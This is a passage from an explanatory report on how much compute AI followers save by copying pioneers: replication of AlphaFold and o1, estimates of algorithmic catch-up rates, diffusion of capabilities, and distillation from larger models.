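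Part of the difference in accuracy may come from compute rather than knowledge. Baek and colleagues' chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used fragments totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one graphics card for most proteins, after an hour and a half of searching databases.

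Followers got closer once they had the details. *OpenProteinSet* describes a later replication, OpenFold, which its developers trained on 44 A100 chips. On 90 protein structures from the next contest, scored with a different measure of accuracy, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The remaining obstacle was the cost of training the full model from scratch, which the developers found too high, so they used AlphaFold 2 to produce some of the training data.

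### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more training and with more time to think. The announcement includes some examples of the model's full reasoning, but users see only summaries. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full reasoning from users.

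This was still useful to rivals. According to *o1 a technical primer*, the computer scientist Sasha Rush thought outsiders could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement. Epoch AI's author had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. Even if that's true, the real lag was longer, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

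DeepSeek still had to work some things out by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two approaches that failed: training a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and searching systematically through a tree of possible continuations. The primer concludes that o1 does not use explicit search, so a fuller announcement of o1 might have spared DeepSeek the second attempt. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model for correct final answers in the required format and leaving the reasoning unconstrained.

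DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the results gave it the confidence to scale up to 660 billion. In a cost table it later added to the paper, DeepSeek reports that the final stages of training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The table leaves out the smaller model and the failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on its search.

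The table improves on the earlier estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at their full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the reported hours would amount to only 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches at most a fifth of that speed, which would mean 1 × 10^23 FLOP or less. DeepSeek therefore probably used no more compute on this step than OpenAI did, and possibly far less.

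DeepSeek was also well prepared. Its reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm its own researchers had published months before o1 came out. A company without that experience, or without a base model as good as V3, would have had more work to do after reading the same announcement.

### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's V3, or both. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

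Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no compute to develop, mostly because they do the same calculation faster, so checking that the result is as good doesn't require training a whole model. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight H100 chips.

The compute used to develop an innovation is a poor guide to its value. The Transformer's experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, while those behind Chinchilla scaling took 1.05 × 10^23, about 2,600 times as much, but Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a far larger gain. Since they attribute most of the progress they measured to these two changes, counting all 36 innovations equally can't show how much progress would still have happened under a limit on compute.

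The innovations listed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) required about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. If the whole search took no more compute than that, a follower that skipped all of it would still need about 70% of the leader's total. That share looks far too high given that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute goes to things other than final runs.

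Much of the difference probably comes from what the papers leave out. Barnett counted only experiments that appear in the paper introducing each innovation, so the count misses most failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in larger models. The list also excludes post-training and anything closed companies haven't published. Followers can skip the failed attempts because the paper describes what worked, but they sometimes still have to run the large-scale checks, which may be expensive.

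Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (likely range 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, a typical one will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Training compute for notable models has grown faster, at about fourfold a year. A single published innovation therefore takes less and less compute relative to a final training run, and followers will save proportionally less by not having to develop it themselves, unless pioneers also try more ideas.

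### Imitation in older industries

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of the cost of imitation, for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator on average and took about 70% as long. Rivals had copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers relied on estimates from the innovating firms.

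The cost ratio varied widely around the average, and for about half of the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that part of the variation depends on how much of the innovator's cost went on research. The formula for AI suggests why. Mansfield's costs include factories, equipment and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for too, like the final training run. If these make up most of the cost, imitation can't be very cheap. At OpenAI, final runs are only about a tenth of research compute, so there is more room to save, at least if we leave out staff and the cost of serving customers.

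But for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. Often the innovator had know-how from developing and making related products, which its patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily acquire. AI companies have similar know-how, such as how to keep a large training run stable, or what DeepSeek learned from its earlier work on reinforcement learning. A follower can hire people who have this know-how, but reading a paper may not be enough to acquire it.

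Patents offered little protection. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper by forcing the innovator to reveal information it was keeping secret. OpenAI similarly chose secrecy when it hid o1's reasoning.

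### Followers still experiment, and pioneers copy too

Epoch AI objects that copying has not removed the need for experiments. It bases this on Denain and Wu's figures, in which MiniMax spent about 77% of its research compute on things other than final runs, and Z.ai spent about 88%.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a follower may use the compute it saves for its own research. DeepSeek, for example, developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Research compute also includes generating training data, which a company may need no matter how much it already knows. The shares show how followers choose to use their compute, and followers could perhaps copy a given model with much less.

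We would expect MiniMax's larger share for final runs if followers can skip some of the search, but Z.ai's share is hardly different from OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also point out that a follower can cut down on experiments by training on a rival's outputs, so even a clear difference in shares would not show that it came from knowing what works.

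Copying also helps pioneers. Large American companies read the academic literature and can study Chinese open-weight models in detail, while their own best models are mostly closed. Researchers move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI and from universities to the richest labs. Labs with more compute tend to pay more. Epoch AI puts the salaries of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

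In the first example, the follower ran 20 experiments and used 30% as much compute as the pioneer. If other people's work lets the pioneer skip 30 of its 90 experiments, the pioneer uses 700 units instead of 1,000, and the follower's ratio rises to 43%. The pioneer can use the 300 units it saved for three more final runs, or for 30 experiments that nobody else has tried.

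## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Followers also save compute by arriving later, even if they learn nothing from the pioneer directly. How much they save depends on the lag and on the catch-up efficiency, g. This is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60. A tenfold saving takes two years of waiting at the low end and seven months at the high end.

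### Catching up and advancing the frontier

People use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. One is catch-up efficiency, which compares the first model actually trained to a certain level with later models that reach it with less compute. Anyone can look up the release dates and test scores, and outsiders can often estimate the compute.

Efficiency at the frontier means how much new methods add to the strongest models. To measure it directly, someone would have to build today's best model with the methods of, say, 2020 and see how much compute that took. Nobody has done this because it would waste a huge amount of money, so researchers infer the answer. Some train small models with old methods and extrapolate to larger ones. Others estimate how much of the improvement in ability comes from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods, so any error in the estimated effect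 of compute also distorts the estimated effect of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this second approach to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain.

The catch-up rate may be the faster of the two, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows that the goal is achievable. The follower's saving depends on the catch-up rate, but some of the best-known estimates were designed to measure something closer to the other rate.

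### Estimates from predicting text

The usual starting point is a rate of about 3 a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They assumed that a model's prediction error, L, depends on its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

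L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. A 2020 model therefore counts as a larger 2015 model trained on more data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the rate for compute. The best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a factor between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

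This estimate is probably too low for followers today. It covers only pre-training, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and it stops before reasoning models. It also measures how well models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks, where carefully chosen training data can help a lot.

The estimate may also be too high. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reports a colleague's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

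Still, other measurements are close to the central figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares it with an estimate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The price of using a language model of fixed ability has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training to make models cheaper to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the part due to algorithms is again close to the rate for pre-training.

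### Estimates from benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability at tasks instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related each model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises a model's score, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from 12 of Meta's Llama models in three families, because models in the same family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5. The calculated b for the strongest models rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each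 year.

Small differences in k matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

In an appendix, the same researchers measured catch-up directly. They sorted models into narrow, overlapping bands of ability. In each band, they started with the first model to reach it and tracked each later model that used less compute than any before it. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The researchers call the method "quite unreliable". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

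A much larger sample shows that the estimate depends on which models are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest group of releases and the latest. The midpoints of the two groups are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

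The least compute needed to reach a modest score fell much faster. Among the major developers, it fell by a factor of 50 within the period, or at least 6 a year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or more than 50 a year.

The gap between 3.5 and 50 comes largely from the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' models, even after adjusting for developer and date. A line through the models that used the least compute at each date is based on extreme cases, which an ordinary follower can't count on matching. Some of those models were tuned for that kind of test, and others have had their compute underestimated.

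### Scher's estimate

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. It uses training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

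Across 12 thresholds, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. Scher also calculated an average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more, and got 57, which he rounded to 60. Of the nine thresholds that counted towards that average, six gave rates between about 9 and 26, and the other three gave 70, 210 and 30,000. Without the 30,000, the average would fall from 57 to about 25, so the median is the safer summary.

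Scher's own estimate, after considering other evidence, was a rate of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. Two months later, Epoch AI's Ho gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and did better on the benchmarks. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. A single pair can't establish a trend, and Scher picked these two partly because both were unusually efficient for their time. But the same company made both, so the reduction can't be due to one developer being more efficient than another.

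The newer model is a reasoning model, however, and writes far more text to reach an answer. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At Scher's preferred prices, running the tests cost about $38 instead of $3.40, or about 11 times more, for a model that took 11 times less compute to train. The extra reasoning doesn't explain all of the reduction in training compute, because the two base models were also very close in ability before any reasoning training.

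| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements shared across the field | about 3.5 times | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct method | Cheapest models in each band of ability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
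| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher), median | Cheapest models at each threshold | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI (Scher), overall view | Best guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

### Objections and replies

In a detailed exchange about Scher's post, a critic argued that the figure of 60 depended on a few wasteful models. According to the critic, xAI and Meta had used extra compute on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to make up for less efficient methods, so later developers could easily match those models with less compute. The critic saw this as different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and thought a single average was accurate for neither.

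Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed to thresholds that those models hadn't influenced, where the rates were still between 16 and 26. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong but still thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models.

The critic also thought the spread of results showed that the method was unreliable. With only the most trustworthy compute estimates, the rates ranged from 1.2 to 19,000 a year, and some versions of the analysis that included Grok 4 gave figures in the billions or higher. Scher replied that this was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the results were still well above 3. That seems right, but random noise would raise the results as well as spread them out, because the method always selects the model that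 appears to have used the least compute.

The starting points are another weakness. GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models almost certainly passed the lower thresholds earlier with less compute, but the data lacks either their scores or their compute. The lines for those thresholds therefore start too high and fall too steeply. Scher partly corrected for this by giving the lowest three thresholds less weight. Closed models such as o1 are also missing because nobody outside OpenAI knows their compute, and the two disagreed about which direction this biases the result.

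Scher accepted that benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. A newer, smaller model can therefore match an older one on the index but do worse in ordinary use.

They disagreed more about reasoning. The critic argued that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources a capability took, but no longer is when a model does much of its work after training. Scher thought this mattered little for dangerous uses. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so even a much higher running cost would hardly deter an attacker. The critic replied that running costs matter a good deal for useful work at the limit of what models can do. Both points can hold, because a follower can ignore running costs if it only wants to show it has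 reached a level, but not if it has to serve millions of customers.

The critic eventually agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low, and made a forecast that implied a factor of about 13 over the following year, not far from Scher's 20.

### A lower reading

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the algorithms themselves have improved far more slowly. Excluding the Transformer and the later correction to the balance between model size and data, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to models that use only part of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and perhaps 2 to techniques that earlier studies left out. Byrnes stresses that he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training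 language models.

Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better algorithms by 5, fuller use of the chips by 2.5, and better data by 8. These are guesses chosen to fit the total. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for training, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year.

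This is compatible with a much higher catch-up rate for recent models, because Byrnes is mainly asking where the savings come from. He attributes much of them to data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones. The source matters to a follower because it can read about a better algorithm in a paper, but it has to buy or produce good data, or get access to a stronger model that can generate it.

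Some evidence suggests that catch-up is also uneven across skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pre-training budget. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models also described later ones with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the score achievable with a given budget kept rising. If compute requirements had been falling 16-fold a year for every skill, all six curves should have become outdated quickly. A follower that concentrates on mathematics can probably save more compute by waiting than one that wants a broadly capable model.

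### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic's forecast was 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

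The date has passed, but the forecast can't be scored as written because the scale has changed. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tests in January 2026, and the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. No model reached 65 on the new scale, though a good open-weight model had reached it on the old one in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced another revision in June, which gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. The current version is 5.0.1, with nine evaluations. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

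Small models have improved a lot. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the version then in use, one point below DeepSeek's newest flagship, V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B is therefore almost certainly better than V3.2-Exp, but Willison gives no figure for its training compute. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, its compute would match Scher's central prediction only if it was trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, and would fall within his interval only if it was trained on at most 12 trillion. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on that many would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly less than V3.2-Exp, though for a stronger model. A smaller model may have met the target with less compute.

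The Epoch Capabilities Index is a possible substitute. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, V3.2-Exp scores 144 on the index and has fallen from 10th of 142 models at its release to 100th of 242. To settle the forecast with this index, someone would have to estimate the training compute of the smallest models that score 144.

### How much a follower saves by waiting

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years, and a developer who reaches that capability L years after the leader needs 1/g^L as much compute as the leader did.

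| Fall in compute per year | Wait for a tenfold saving | Saving after 3 months | Saving after 7 months | Saving after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 12 months | 1.8 times | 3.8 times | 10 times |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 16 times |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 times | 10.9 times | 60 times |

Waiting three months cuts the compute a follower needs by less than a factor of 3, even at the highest rate. If a follower three months behind needs only a tenth of the pioneer's compute, most of the reduction must come from something else. For a follower a year behind, a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed would explain the full reduction.

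The seven-month column corresponds to the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3. If g is 3, that delay leaves a factor of about five of V3's roughly tenfold saving unexplained. If g is 16, it leaves a factor of two, and if g is 60, it explains the whole saving. DeepSeek could therefore be an exceptional developer or an ordinary one, depending on g alone.

Scher's rates already include much of what followers save through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He kept distilled models in his data because followers do learn from existing models. For example, a follower might be six months behind and able to cut its compute threefold through distillation alone. At Scher's median rate of 16 times a year, six months saves a factor of 4, and multiplying that by 3 to get 12 would count some of the saving twice. At the pre-training rate of 3 times a year, six months saves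 a factor of 1.7, and adding distillation gives about 5. Even that may involve some double counting, because the pre-training estimate can't separate better data from better algorithms.

All these rates also describe only final training runs. They exclude the compute used for the follower's experiments and for developing any stronger model whose outputs the follower used.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

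Rising efficiency helps pioneers as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, reach a higher level for the same money.

A longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), writes performance p as a function of the money i spent on training compute:

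p = f_a(f_h(i))

The dollar cost of reaching a fixed capability falls for two reasons. Cheaper hardware lets the same money buy more compute, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. The price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, a gain of about 1.4 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that would cut the dollar cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year.

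Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. The table shows what each can achieve, measured by the compute that the original methods would have needed.

| | Budget of 100 | Budget of 10 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| After 2 years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

At the start, only the largest spender can reach a capability level that takes 100 units of compute. The middle developer reaches it after one year and the smallest after two. By then the largest spender is far beyond it, and each developer still leads the next largest by a factor of 10. If algorithmic gains are larger for bigger training runs, the gap widens.

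The estimates in the Rosetta Stone paper give a rough idea of how long such a gap lasts. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 points, and the frontier has risen by about 0.55 points a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore trail by about eight and a half months, as long as both compute budgets grew at the same rate. Waiting reduces the compute this follower needs to reach any given level, but it doesn't help the follower catch up with the leader.

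Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret, both of which widen the gap. Mertens and colleagues estimate that 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from compute. The training compute of the best-scoring models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, far more than the gains they attribute to shared algorithmic progress or to any developer's own techniques.

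The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better system would add little, and cheaper ones have caught up. In other fields a small advantage is worth a lot. A trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side. Followers can therefore expect to do well where meeting a fixed standard is enough, but badly where customers pay to be ahead of someone else.

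The biggest spenders will also usually discover dangerous abilities first, and Pilz and colleagues consider the time before others can reproduce them critical for preparing defences. The length of that period depends heavily on g. If an ability first appears in a training run with 100 times the compute that a smaller group can afford, the group will have to wait about 50 months with g at 3 a year, 20 months at 16, and less than 14 months at 60. Cheaper hardware shortens all three waits.

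*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses the same range, a yearly fall by a factor of 3 to 60, and applies it to rules that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall after one year to 3.3 × 10^24 at the low rate, or 1.7 × 10^23 at the high one. If requirements kept falling, people could eventually train dangerous models on a single consumer graphics card, and regulators would have no large cluster to monitor.

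## Learning from the pioneer's models, weights and data

Followers can also reduce their own compute needs by directly using what other developers have built. They can train on the answers of a pioneer's model (distillation), start from a model whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download, or buy training data a pioneer has already paid for.

### How distillation works

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described how a small model, the student, can learn to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible answer. If the teacher labels a photograph "wolf" with 60% probability and "husky" with 35%, the student learns that wolves and huskies look alike, which it could not learn from the answer "wolf" alone.

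Companies that sell access to their models don't supply these probabilities, so outsiders can train only on the text of the answers. People call this distillation too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, prefers to call it synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

A follower begins by collecting prompts, which are questions and tasks that cover the skill it wants. Lambert puts a typical collection at around a million prompts in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks good prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially when the student will later need a place to practise each task, such as a software project with tests. The follower sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones. A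 program can check a mathematical result or run code, so the follower can ask for several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass.

The student trains on the remaining answers by supervised fine-tuning, or slightly earlier, during mid-training, a late stage of pre-training. It learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, so it picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

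After that, the follower does its own reinforcement learning. This method makes the student's own successful attempts more likely, so another model can't write the answers for it. Writing those attempts takes most of the compute at this stage. According to a summary by Lambert, Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, went through supervised fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning: for reasoning, for tasks with many steps and tools, and for general use.

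A teacher model can still help by grading the student model's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that judging whether a whole program has been correctly translated into another programming language takes much more ability than checking a sum. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies gain much this way, because the strongest models cost too much to use as graders in a full-scale training run.

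The copying step takes very little compute. DeepSeek released several students alongside R1, made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimates that these contain about 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over them takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many. Pre-training the base model therefore takes nearly all the compute, so distillation saves a lot only if a smaller or less thoroughly trained base model can reach the same level.

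### How much it saves

The table shows how well that works by comparing R1's students on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, which has easier competition problems; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The compute figures for the students assume that every size of Qwen2.5 was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens.

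| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training compute (10^24 FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 3.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 1.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 0.76 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 0.16 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

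The largest student's base model took slightly more pre-training compute than R1's, yet the student scored lower than R1 on all three tests. The 7-billion-parameter student used less than a quarter as much compute as R1 and reached 95% of its score on MATH, but only about 70% on the other two tests. The smallest student used a twentieth as much and reached 86% of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only 9 percentage points above random guessing.

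Epoch AI interprets these results as showing that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Doing well on MATH depends on working through problems carefully, which a small model can learn from examples. GPQA's science questions also require facts, and a small model has less room to store them. DeepSeek also built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which gave them a head start on MATH.

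If a follower wants to match a pioneer across the board, its compute saving is limited to the smallest saving it can make in any one area. If distillation lets it use a hundredth of the compute for mathematics, a quarter for science and two thirds for recalling obscure facts, it needs two thirds overall, because a single base model has to serve all three purposes. A company that only cares about mathematics would get the hundredfold saving.

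Measurements across many skills suggest that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most distillation could have saved.

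The sixfold figure also leaves out the compute used to produce the data. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. For comparison, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours, though on different chips.

OpenAI's "mini" models are probably close to the best case for distillation, since OpenAI has full access to the teacher models. Based on the mini models' speed, Epoch AI thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models are often worse at recalling facts, and they are well behind on some benchmarks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

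### Starting from someone else's weights

A follower that downloads an open-weight base model can skip pre-training. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and anyone can continue training from its weights. DeepSeek itself started from Alibaba's weights when it trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

It's hard to tell how many Chinese companies build their main models this way. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* is an anecdotal account of a week of conversations in Beijing in early 2026, and it presents its examples as unverified claims. Someone at a leading lab told the newsletter's author that Moonshot AI had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek's V3, and that Z.ai had built GLM-5 on V3.2. Another person said people in their organisation believed that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

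"Built on" is also ambiguous. A company that reuses V3's weights skips the pre-training run, but one that reuses only V3's published design still has to do its own pre-training and skips only the experiments behind that design. Public documents suggest that Moonshot did a lot of training for Kimi K2.5. According to an Nvidia description cited by AI Proem, Moonshot started from its own K2 base model and pre-trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3.

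A company that relies on another company's weights can't start until they are released, and the quality of the base model limits what it can build. If many Chinese companies depend on DeepSeek, a delay at DeepSeek delays all of them.

### Buying the pioneer's data later

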